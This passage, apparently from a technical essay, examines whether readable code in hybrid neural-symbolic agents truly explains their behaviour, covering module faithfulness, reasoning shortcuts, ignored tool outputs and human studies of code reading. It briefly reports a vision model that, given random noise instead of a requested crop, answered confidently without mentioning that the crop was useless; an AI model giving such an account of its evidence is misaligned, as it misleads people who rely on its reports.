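The design of `count` mattered a great deal. The module is meant to turn a list of boxes, each with a probability, into a number. One version also received the boxes' visual features and had enough trainable layers to use them. Such a module can count black dogs by itself, whatever `find` and `filter` return. When the final answer is wrong, training can correct it by adjusting `count`, so the earlier modules get little useful feedback.

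The simplest alternative adds up the boxes' probabilities. It has nothing to train and no access to the picture, so training can correct a wrong count only by changing what `find` and `filter` return. It can still miscount, because 20 boxes that each have a 5 percent probability of being a dog add up to a count of one. A third version learns to discount overlapping and improbable boxes, using fewer than 300 trainable parameters and no visual features.

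The researchers added two changes to this third version. They hid the rest of the sentence from each module, so that `find[dogs]` could not use the word "black", and they first trained `find` and `filter` on pictures with labelled boxes. The faithfulness scores below run from 0 to 1, but the highest possible overall score was 0.89 because the modules could choose only among boxes that a separate detector had proposed.

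| Network | Accuracy (percent) | Faithfulness, all modules | Faithfulness, `find` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `count` sees the picture | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| `count` adds up probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| `count` discounts overlaps | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| The same, other words hidden | 67.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| The same, labelled boxes first | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| The same, both measures | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

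The most accurate network had the least faithful modules, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have chosen it. In one picture, its `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, but `count` still returned the correct number, three. Even in the most faithful network, `find` was unreliable, scoring 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the data, and 0.05 for safety pins.

When a program lacks a function, the networks behind its other functions can also end up doing the missing function's work. If no step picks the largest number, `find[touchdown]` must return only the longest touchdown when the question asks for it. On DROP, removing the sorting and comparison functions worsened the faithfulness score from 6.5 to 8.4, where lower is better.

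Faithful modules did not always make a better system. When the test programs had a different structure from those in training, the least faithful of three image networks tended to do best. But in one experiment on DROP, where the network was trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums, supervising the modules' outputs raised the F1 score from 32.3 to 78.3. Faithfulness helps more dependably with attribution. If `find` has a faithfulness score of 0.12, a log entry showing that it missed a dog is almost no help in explaining why the answer was wrong.

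### Catch-all callees

Some functions are so general that they can do the whole task alone. Subramanian and colleagues added one called `extract-answer` to their DROP network. It picks an answer directly from the passage, so a program can consist of that one call. In networks trained without example programs, adding it raised F1 from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened the faithfulness score from 6.9 to 9.5 (lower is better). Whenever a program used only `extract-answer`, the other modules learned nothing from that question, and the shared text encoder learned to do the reasoning internally.

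The same possibility exists in systems that use ready-made networks. Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, had the code-writing model Codex answer questions about pictures by writing Python. One of its functions, `simple_query()`, puts a question about an image to BLIP-2, a vision-language model that can answer many benchmark questions unaided. Codex could therefore write this:

```python
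def execute_command(image):
    return ImagePatch(image).simple_query("Are all the dogs black?")
```

The code is readable, but it does little more than pass on BLIP-2's output, so any explanation of the answer has to come from BLIP-2.

Surís and colleagues say their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction", because Python does the logic and pretrained networks do the perception. This is a fair answer to the problem with `find` and `filter`, since ViperGPT's networks were not trained together on final answers and so could not learn to redistribute the work. But it does not cover `simple_query()`, whose contract is to answer any question, because that function can do all the reasoning and still meet its contract.

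Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, tested how much of ViperGPT's performance came from BLIP-2. The published system had used a different selection of functions for each benchmark. When they gave it the full set every time, its average advantage over BLIP-2 alone on two benchmarks fell from 8.7 points to −0.8. They then removed functions so that BLIP-2 was the only network ViperGPT's programs could call. The programs often consisted of a single call, and ViperGPT reached 95 percent of its previous score on questions with free-form answers and 122 percent on multiple-choice questions. With every network except BLIP-2 available, it reached 84 and 87 percent, respectively.

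Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that BLIP-2 accounts for most of the system's performance. The version without BLIP-2 kept 84 percent of the full system's score, which seems to contradict this, though it could simply mean that the other networks are good substitutes. The figure also depends heavily on the scoring method, which used a language model to judge whether each free-form answer was right. Under the benchmarks' own rules, which compare wording, the version without BLIP-2 kept only about 44 percent of the full system's score, while the version with only BLIP-2 kept about 97 percent. On one benchmark, OK-VQA, the version without BLIP-2 scored 49.6 with the language model as judge and 7.7 under the original rule. In a check of cases where the two methods disagreed, the language model was right 93 percent of the time, but the check did not include answers from the version without BLIP-2.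 The case for BLIP-2's importance may therefore be stronger than the language model's scores suggest.

On A-OKVQA's multiple-choice questions, BLIP-2 scored 26.2 percent when it answered directly and 58.9 percent when a ViperGPT program called it. Some of the gain may come from InstructGPT, a separate language model, rather than from the program. InstructGPT matched the program's finished answer to the nearest choice, whereas BLIP-2 on its own had to rank the choices by probability.

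### Right answers from wrong symbols

A network can also return symbols that mean something other than their names while the program's final answers stay correct. Marconato, Vergari and Teso (2023) call these cases reasoning shortcuts in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* and describe them as unintended optima of the training objective. Training that reaches one has worked as designed, and no other solution would score better on that objective.

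*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car whose program stops it for a pedestrian or a red light. The network that reports pedestrians and red lights learns only from whether the car should have stopped. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light, and every red light as a pedestrian, gets a perfect score. If an engineer reuses that network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will then drive on when a pedestrian is in the road.

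Write f for the network, f* for the intended reading of a picture, and β for the program that turns symbols into an answer. Training on answers is satisfied whenever

β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)) for every training picture x

This forces f to equal f* only if β gives a different answer for every combination of symbols. The car's program doesn't, because it answers "stop" for three of the four combinations of pedestrian and red light. A flexible enough network could report any of those three in place of any other, so there are 3³ = 27 error-free ways to assign the symbols, and only one is correct.

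Shortcuts are possible when the program gives the same answer for different symbols, the training examples leave the ambiguity open, the training objective does not penalise wrong symbols, and the network is flexible enough to learn the wrong symbols. More data helps in some tasks but not in others. For example, even a training set with every combination of pedestrians and lights would not separate the two symbols, because the rule treats them identically.

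In arithmetic, more examples do help. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits and a program adds them, and the only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading, because the first means 5 must be read as 5, and the other sums then determine the remaining digits.

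Another remedy is to train the network on several tasks that use the same symbols. The table shows how many ways of reading the four digits fit the original two examples, assuming the network reads each digit as a number from 0 to 9.

| What the training labels contain | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The sum | 60 |
| The sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The sum and the product | 4 |
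| All three | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues write that the sum and the product together rule out every reading except the intended one. This is a slip, since exchanging 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, and it shows that even people looking for shortcuts can easily miss one.

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols, for example by marking which pictures contain pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues collect results in which such labels removed all shortcuts in digit arithmetic and in two tests with simple shapes, but not in a driving benchmark based on dashcam pictures. A very flexible network can learn the labelled combinations correctly and still get the others wrong, so in the worst case somebody has to label every combination. Using a large pretrained model to produce the labels is cheaper, but the network then trains on that model's mistakes. One can also require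 that the symbols contain enough information to redraw the picture. This penalises a network that reads both 2 and 5 as 4, but not one that consistently swaps two digits.

Hybrid agents that call ready-made networks mostly avoid the problem because those networks usually aren't trained on the agent's final answers. Such training can bring the problem back. Wan and colleagues trained BLIP through VisProg's programs without labels for the intermediate steps. The final answers became more accurate, but that doesn't show whether BLIP's intermediate answers did too. BLIP could already answer questions before this training, which probably made a complete swap of meanings unlikely.

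### Outputs that nobody uses

A callee may do what its name describes and still contribute nothing, because the agent ignores its output. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, which studies six vision-language models that can zoom in on part of a picture before answering. In each agent, one neural network requests the crop, receives it and answers the question, so there is no separate program logic to examine.

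They intervened at three levels. The policy-level test compares the model's accuracy with and without the tool. The trajectory-level test lets the model request crops as usual but returns a random part of the same picture each time. The table gives accuracy in percent on V*, a set of 191 questions about small details. For the last column, the researchers made the model answer when it reached the limit of 12 calls.

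| Model | No tool | Tool | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |

DeepEyes requested about one crop per question, and what the crop showed made no difference. When the researchers returned random noise for a question about a glove, the model wrote that the glove was "indeed" made of a flexible material like rubber. It may well have seen the glove in the full picture, which it still had, but it did not mention that the crop was useless. Thyme's small change is less informative because it used the tool only about once in ten questions.

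The lower three models clearly responded to the crops, but the size of the drop in their scores is misleading because they often identified a crop as wrong and requested another until they ran out of calls. Mini-o3 reached the limit on 84.8 percent of the questions. Forcing an answer brought Qwen3-VL-8B back to 73.0 percent, still 18.1 points below its normal score. Wang and colleagues consider this remaining drop consistent with a loss of useful evidence, but that can't fully explain it, because the model scored 84.2 percent with no crops. Irrelevant pictures probably caused much of the drop by distracting or misleading the model.

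The step-level test examines a single call. It measures g, the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one, after the real crop and again after a random crop in its place:

Visual Evidence Gain = g(real crop) − g(random crop)

Everything before the crop is identical whether the crop is real or random, so the difference between the two results isolates the picture's effect. For DeepEyes, g rose by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one, so about 87 percent of the improvement came from making the call, regardless of what the crop contained. For Qwen3-VL-8B, g rose by 0.200 after a real crop and 0.001 after a random one, so nearly all of the average improvement depended on the picture. Even so, 56 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls had almost no effect, often because the model was already nearly certain of the correct answer.

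The researchers then sorted the runs into four groups. In the first, the model made no call. In the second, "Calling Without Looking", either the model already strongly favoured the correct answer or no crop helped. In the third, "Looking Without Planning", a crop helped but the model kept requesting more after it was nearly certain, or ran out of calls. They called the remaining runs "Calibrated". For Qwen3-VL-8B, 70.7 percent of runs were in the second group and 20.9 percent were calibrated. The calibrated runs added 7.6 points, but small losses in the other groups reduced the overall gain to 6.9.

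This concentration is unsurprising because it partly follows from the definitions. A run counts as calibrated only if at least one crop moved the model towards the correct answer, and many of the runs in the second group had no room to improve. The low share of calibrated runs is more informative, ranging from 7.9 percent for DeepEyes to 45.0 percent for Mini-o3.

A tool may also matter during training and then fall out of use. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, trained Mini-o3 further on questions about the three-dimensional arrangement of objects. The share of runs that used the zoom tool fell from around 20 percent to about 2 percent, while accuracy rose to 59.2 percent. A version that could never use the tool reached 58.1 percent. Kim and colleagues suggest that early use of the tool acts as scaffolding for later reasoning without it. The 1.1-point gap is weak evidence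 for this, since two training runs can easily differ by that much. If they are right, removing the tool from the finished agent would have almost no effect and so would not reveal what the tool contributed during training.

### Calls that help and calls that harm

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, measured how individual tool calls affected the answers of an agent with six tools, including a text reader, an object detector and a cropping tool. They made the agent choose an answer just before and just after each of 15,782 calls. The call changed a wrong answer to a right one in 11.8 percent of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 9.9 percent. In the other 78.3 percent, the call did not change whether the answer was right.

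The 78.3 percent may include outputs that the agent used, because a call can make the agent more confident in the same answer or supply a fact that becomes useful at a later step. But many of the calls seem to have been unnecessary. Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier on questions from a different source to block unpromising calls. It reduced calls per question from 2.73 to 1.00, and average accuracy went from 70.8 to 71.2 percent.

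The harmful calls point to the opposite problem, in which the agent relies too much on a tool's output. In one experiment, researchers told a model that a detector had not found an object that was plainly in the picture. The model's probability of saying the object was visible averaged 0.142, compared with 0.993 when the reported detection was correct. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradicted the picture raised the average only to 0.461. These results don't conflict with the finding that DeepEyes ignored its crops, because the models and tools were different. A sentence that states the answer may also be harder to ignore than a picture the model has to interpret.

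In a hybrid agent, a taint tracker can show that one called function's output reaches another, but not that the second function uses it. For example, `ask()` receives a picture of the nearer cup, but the model may answer based on what cups on such tables usually contain.

### Tests that reveal the difference

A developer can check whether a callee has taken over another component's work by comparing its outputs with its contract. The test needs pictures for which the stated job and the suspected job require different outputs. If every dog in the test set is black, `find[dogs]` and a search for black dogs give the same outputs. For the detector that reports only empty cups, 50 pictures of full cups would be enough to expose the problem. For the car, the useful pictures show either a pedestrian or a red light, but not both.

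If nobody has labelled the intermediate outputs, Marconato and colleagues suggest training several copies of the network to high accuracy on the final answers and comparing the symbols they output. If two copies disagree about whether a picture contains a pedestrian, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the copies may have learned the same shortcut.

Restricting what a callee can see prevents it from taking over some of the work meant for the rest of the program. For example, a counter doesn't need the picture, and `find[dogs]` doesn't need the word "black". If accuracy falls when a developer removes such information, the callee was probably using it for something outside its job. The developer should retrain the callee after the change where possible, as Subramanian and colleagues did, because unfamiliar input alone can also make a network fail. With a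 catch-all callee, the developer can restrict the program to narrow questions about parts of the picture. It also helps to run a one-line program that sends the callee the whole question, since a longer program that scores no better has added nothing to accuracy.

Corrupting a callee's output shows whether anything depends on it. The replays that used an answer about a different cup tested this for the picture passed to `ask()`. Runs that end without an answer need to be counted separately. Otherwise, an agent that keeps retrying will seem to depend on the output more than it does. As in any replay, the choice of substitute affects the result. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8 percent on V* with blank crops, about twice its score with random crops, and in at least one case it treated the blank crop as a technical fault and went back to the original picture.

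Corruption would not reveal that the detector reports only empty cups, because the robot depends completely on the detector's output. Checking the contract would miss DeepEyes's problem, because the zoom tool returned exactly the part of the picture specified in the model's call.

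## Why readable code can mislead its readers

The case for hybrid agents often rests on a short argument:

1. The agent's code is readable.
2. The code determines what the agent does.
3. Therefore, anyone who reads the code knows why the agent acted.

*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) makes a version of this argument for small programs that schedule jobs. A user can check a few conditions to find the branch the program took. One rule prioritizes the job with the most work left whenever a weighted sum is positive. The sum rises with the number of available operations and falls as their durations vary more. The argument seems sound there because the program can count operations and compare durations with ordinary arithmetic.

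For a hybrid agent, the second premise is only partly true. The action is P(x, c₁, …, cₙ), so the code determines it only once the networks have returned their outputs. This is easy to overlook because line 6 of the table-clearing program reads like "if the cup is empty". The line tests whether the variable `answer` holds the string "yes", which is a model's output about one picture. In the coffee run, the comparison worked correctly, but the model had returned "yes" for a full cup.

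*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) distinguishes interpretable structure from interpretable variables. A decision tree has a clear structure, but a threshold in it explains little if it applies to a transformed variable that means nothing to people. This problem is harder to notice in hybrid agents, because a variable named `answer` seems meaningful and gives the reader no reason to look further.

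The programs also often use the outputs without checking them. Gao and colleagues criticise programs in the style of Code as Policies for not checking the boxes, outlines and positions that the perception functions return: "perception is trusted, not verified". An error in the middle of a long task may then go unnoticed until the end.

The criticism is a little too sweeping. Even the table-clearing program checks whether the list of cups is empty, and RoboDuo's programs check the result after every attempt. But RoboDuo's check is itself a model query, so the program still relies on one network's output without verifying it.

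### McDermott's wishful mnemonics

The computer scientist Drew McDermott described the underlying mistake in his 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". He called names like "UNDERSTAND" wishful mnemonics. In a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), he wrote that a researcher who gives this name to the main loop of a program is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and may mislead many people, above all himself. He advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding. According to a blog post with the same title as the essay (Paine, 2009), McDermott admitted to making the essay's mistakes himself.

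Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* quotes another form of the test, in which programmers put meaningless symbols in key places to see whether they still admire their system. Here is the table-clearing program after that treatment:

```python
1  v1 = f1("cup")
2  if len(v1) == 0:
3      stop()
4  v2 = min(v1, key=distance)
5  v3 = f2("Is this cup empty?", v2)
6  if v3 == "yes":
7      f3(v2)
8      f4(v2, "tray")
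```

The robot behaves exactly as before, but a reader can no longer tell that `f3` grasps anything or that `f2` looks at a picture, because only the names suggested it. The actual program logic remains: take the nearest item, send a question to `f2`, and continue only if the reply is "yes". Renaming RoboDuo's `is_task_complete()` would also remove its apparent meaning, since the name suggests a fact about the kitchen while the function returns a model's assessment of the latest camera image.

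McDermott's example was a node labelled HAPPINESS with nothing inside it, whereas `ask()` calls a network that often answers correctly, so its name may be roughly accurate. A developer can test how accurate it is by measuring the callee's module-wise faithfulness, which makes "until proven innocent" a fair standard for a callee.

The test also cannot replace "Is this cup empty?" with a meaningless symbol, because the network receives those words as input. They can still mislead readers, who naturally assume that the wording controls what the network does. Gao and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model on the LIBERO benchmark twice, once with instructions and once with them masked. Over three sets of tasks with 500 trials each, the version with instructions succeeded in 96.2 percent of trials and the version without them in 92.3 percent.

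Another trained controller, π0.5, picked up the alphabet soup and put it in the basket even when its instruction was empty, just as it did when told to. Anyone reading a program that passes "put the soup in the basket" to this controller would have thought the instruction caused the behavior.

These results don't show that controllers ignore instructions in general. The first compares two separately trained networks, and Gao and colleagues point out that LIBERO's starting scenes reveal the task. The second is a single demonstration, but it is enough to show that an English argument in a program is weak evidence of what determined the motion.

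### Why short programs can hide long computations

A short program can be hard to understand, though people often take brevity as a sign that it is easy. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) show this in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* with the line `action = policy.predict(s)`, which looks the same whether `policy` is a small formula or a large network. For MountainCar, a simple control task whose state is two numbers, they "unfold" one such policy into ordinary Python that computes three weighted sums and then finds the largest with two comparisons.

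Kohler and colleagues estimated how hard a policy is to follow, without paying people to read it, by measuring how long it took to choose an action and how much memory it occupied. When the operations were hidden behind a function call, policies of the same type got nearly the same scores even if they had very different numbers of parameters. The scores differed only after unfolding, which replaces the call with the operations written out in full.

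If the model has billions of parameters, unfolding line 5 of the table-clearing program would produce billions of multiplications, too many for anyone to read. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing from the length of the visible program about how much computation it takes to get from the picture to the grasp.

Counting branches is not a much better measure of how many decisions the logic makes. The table-clearing program has two `if` statements, and networks supply both conditions. If the robot receives the same command with its arm in the same position on 100 tables, every difference in its choices comes from a callee. The same would be true of a program with 50 `if` statements if each one tested a model's answer. Kohler and colleagues raise a related objection to counting the nodes of a decision tree, since a single decision passes through only some of them.

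Line counts can also understate how much the program logic affects behavior. One line that limits the arm's speed applies to every movement, whatever the networks return. A more useful count would record, for each branch, whether its condition depends on a callee and how often changing that callee's output changes which path the program takes. Checking the dependence requires taint tracking, and measuring the frequency requires replays.

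### What happens when people read transparent models

The argument so far shows only that readable code could mislead. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on whether it does. In four preregistered experiments, a total of 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model, a weighted sum of features such as floor area and number of bathrooms.

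In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Two groups saw the model's formula, with either two or eight features, and two saw only its predictions. The fifth had no model. The researchers chose the apartments so that both versions of the model gave the same rounded predictions for all the ordinary ones, leaving only the presentation different.

People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. They followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

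The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the formula added $350,000 per bathroom, its prediction was far too high. Although the formula showed exactly where the error came from, people who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't (p = 0.003).

The later experiments narrow this down:

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did seeing the formula make people worse at correcting the error? |
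|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction first | Yes |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd number of rooms | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with detail, so they missed how strange the apartment was. This explanation fits well with the finding that the warning removed the effect without including any information about the model.

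The participants were members of the public using a pricing formula, so the results may not carry over to programmers reading an agent's code. The flaw was also visible as a number on the screen, whereas the flaw in the coffee run was inside a network, where careful reading would not have found it. The experiments also don't firmly show that transparency makes people overconfident. In the first experiment, people trusted the clear two-feature model more than the opaque eight-feature one by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but there was no significant difference in the second.

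One experiment comes closer, because its participants were programmers reading code partly written by a language model. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion (a line that stops the program if a condition is false), and asked whether the assertion was correct for the function. The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions, and it was no higher when their judgments were right.

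One function returned the items that two lists have in common. Its assertion looked plausible but was incorrect, because it failed when an item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw the assertion noticed the error. Experience with Python or with assertions did not predict who would do well.

Most of the assertions came with a comment describing them. When the comment left out one of the conditions, the programmers were right 54.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.7 percent when there was no comment. That difference may be noise, but they were significantly less accurate with incomplete comments than with complete ones. Their confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25, a statistically significant increase. A function name such as `is_task_complete()` resembles an incomplete comment, because it doesn't mention that the check uses one image from one angle. If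 names have the same effect, they would make readers more confident without making them more accurate.

Evidence that names themselves mislead readers is fairly weak. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 undergraduates to work out what short functions would return. The students were right 40.5 percent of the time with the original variable names. Accuracy was 1.8 percentage points lower with meaningless names and 2.4 points lower with misleading ones. With about 120 answers per version, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

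In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson had nine professional developers study six pieces of production code. In three of the pieces, the original names helped no more than single letters, because the names were poor or misleading. In a thesis on the same work, Avidan concludes that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones and can cause errors.

In both studies, readers could check each function's name against its body. Readers of the table-clearing program can't do that for `ask()`, so its name probably influences them more. None of these experiments used code that calls a neural network, and studies that do are hard to find. The claim that readable hybrid agents leave people falsely confident is therefore plausible but untested.

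Having a language model review the code might not help. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that models are sensitive to confusing names too.

### What readable code can guarantee

Readable code is still useful because it gives an investigator places to record a value or replace it. Every replay of the coffee run relied on "yes" passing through a variable before it reached the arm. A single network that turned images directly into motion would have had no such variable.

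Being able to read a model also helps people find its weaknesses. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read their model's formula, noticed how much each bathroom added to the predicted price, and used this to design an apartment that the model would misprice.

The strongest argument for readable code is that it supports proofs. Suppose we want to show that the robot grasps only empty cups. The code alone establishes that `grasp(cup)` runs only after `ask()` has returned "yes" about the same cup, since line 7 is the only line that grasps and nothing changes `cup` between lines 5 and 7. The rest of the proof needs four assumptions:

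| Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|
| The picture shows the cup that the program selected | The detector's box is badly placed, and the picture shows the cup next to it |
| `ask()` returns "yes" only if the cup in the picture is empty | The coffee run |
| Nobody fills the cup before the gripper closes | A guest with a coffee pot |
| `grasp(cup)` picks up that cup and no other | The controller goes for a nearer cup |

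If all four assumptions hold, we can prove that the cup in the gripper is empty. The robot grasped a cup, so `ask()` returned "yes" about the picture. The cup in the picture was therefore empty. It was also the selected cup, it stayed empty, and it is the one in the gripper.

This guarantee narrows the investigation if a full cup ever ends up in the gripper, because at least one of the four assumptions must have failed. But only the second and fourth concern what a network was explicitly told to do, and no proof about the code can establish any of the four. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the robot is useful. If `ask()` always returned "no", the robot would never grasp any cup, full or not.

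No network satisfies a contract like the second one every time, so in practice the guarantee has to be stated in terms of failure rates. If the four assumptions fail for at most 1, 5, 0.5 and 1 percent of cups, the robot grasps a full cup in at most 7.5 percent of cases. Adding the rates gives a valid upper limit even if the failures are related. But the limit holds only for cups like the ones used to measure the rates, and the failure rate could be much higher in a kitchen full of black mugs.

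A small change to the code can also invalidate a guarantee about error rates. Suppose 50 of 100 cups are full, and `ask()` wrongly returns "yes" for 10 percent of the full ones. On a single pass, the robot grasps about five full cups. A programmer then adds a loop that asks again about the rejected cups, in case the model missed an empty one. If the answers are independent, the robot will have grasped about 33 of the 50 full cups after ten passes (1 − 0.9¹⁰ is 65 percent). The new code is just as readable, and the robot still never grasps a cup without a "yes".

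The safest guarantees don't depend on a network. A programmer could add a few lines of code between `place()` and the motors to block any command that would tilt the gripper by more than ten degrees. With working joint sensors and a correct model of the arm, this check would have kept the coffee in the cup whatever the networks returned.

### Better names, types, checks and displays

The easiest remedy is to name variables and functions after what the program measured. `answer` could become `model_reply_from_one_photo`, and `is_task_complete()` could become `model_reports_complete()`. The new names are ugly, but line 6 would no longer read as "if the cup is empty". Avidan's finding about misleading names gives some reason to expect this to help, though that study didn't test renamed model queries.

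A second remedy is to make the callee return its uncertainty. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, do this for robots that plan household tasks. Their system asks a vision-language model whether a statement is true, false or "null", where null means that the picture doesn't show enough. If null is the most likely reply, the probability is set to 0.5. Otherwise it is

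p = p(true) / (p(true) + p(false))

In the trace of the coffee run, the model gave "yes" 0.52 and "no" 0.47, so p would be 0.53. A program that received 0.53 instead of "yes" would have little reason to treat the answer as certain. The system then collects the most likely states of the world until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and looks for a plan that works in all of them. With a threshold of 0.9, it would have to include both an empty cup and a full one, and carrying the cup level works for both.

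Each new picture updates the probability by multiplying the odds:

new odds = old odds × p / (1 − p)

If a second picture, taken from above, gave p = 0.2, the probability that the cup is empty would fall from 0.53 to 0.22. A null reply would leave it at 0.53.

In simulated homes, this made robots more robust and successful than plain true-or-false answers did. Azran and colleagues can also guarantee that the plan covers the true state, but this guarantee too holds only if the model's predictions are accurate enough. One weakness is that the update treats every picture as independent evidence. Five nearly identical pictures that each give 0.7 would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.99, although the last four add almost no information.

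Runtime checks are a third remedy. Some only test the format. A check that `answer` is exactly "yes" or "no" would catch the reply "Yes." with its full stop, but it would accept the wrong "yes" in the coffee run. To catch that error, the check needs information beyond the reply itself. The robot could lift the cup a centimetre, weigh it, and put it down again if it is too heavy. This check has its own contract, that empty cups are light, and a thick empty mug would break it.

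Gao and colleagues want such checks to be independent of the model that chose the action, and to return pass, fail, insufficient evidence, blocked or safety stop. They also record the source of each observation. The extra results matter because a program that can receive only "pass" or "fail" has to treat a blurred picture as one of them.

If a language model writes the checks, people still have to review them, and the programmers in the study by Kaufman and colleagues accepted about half of the incorrect assertions. Running the checks on examples with known answers may be better. When programmers in a ten-person follow-up study decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through an example that broke it.

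Finally, an editor could mark the model-dependent branches when it displays the code, using the labels from a taint tracker. The warning in the fourth apartment experiment suggests that a short message in the right place can help a lot. But that warning appeared only on the two strange apartments. In the table-clearing program, a mark on every model-dependent branch would mean a mark on every branch, and readers would soon stop noticing. It would probably work better to show the scores from a particular run and highlight only the close calls:

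```python
6  if model_reply_from_one_photo == "yes":   # yes 0.52, no 0.47
```

The third apartment experiment suggests that reviewers could also make a habit of judging from the picture whether the cup is empty before they see the model's answer.
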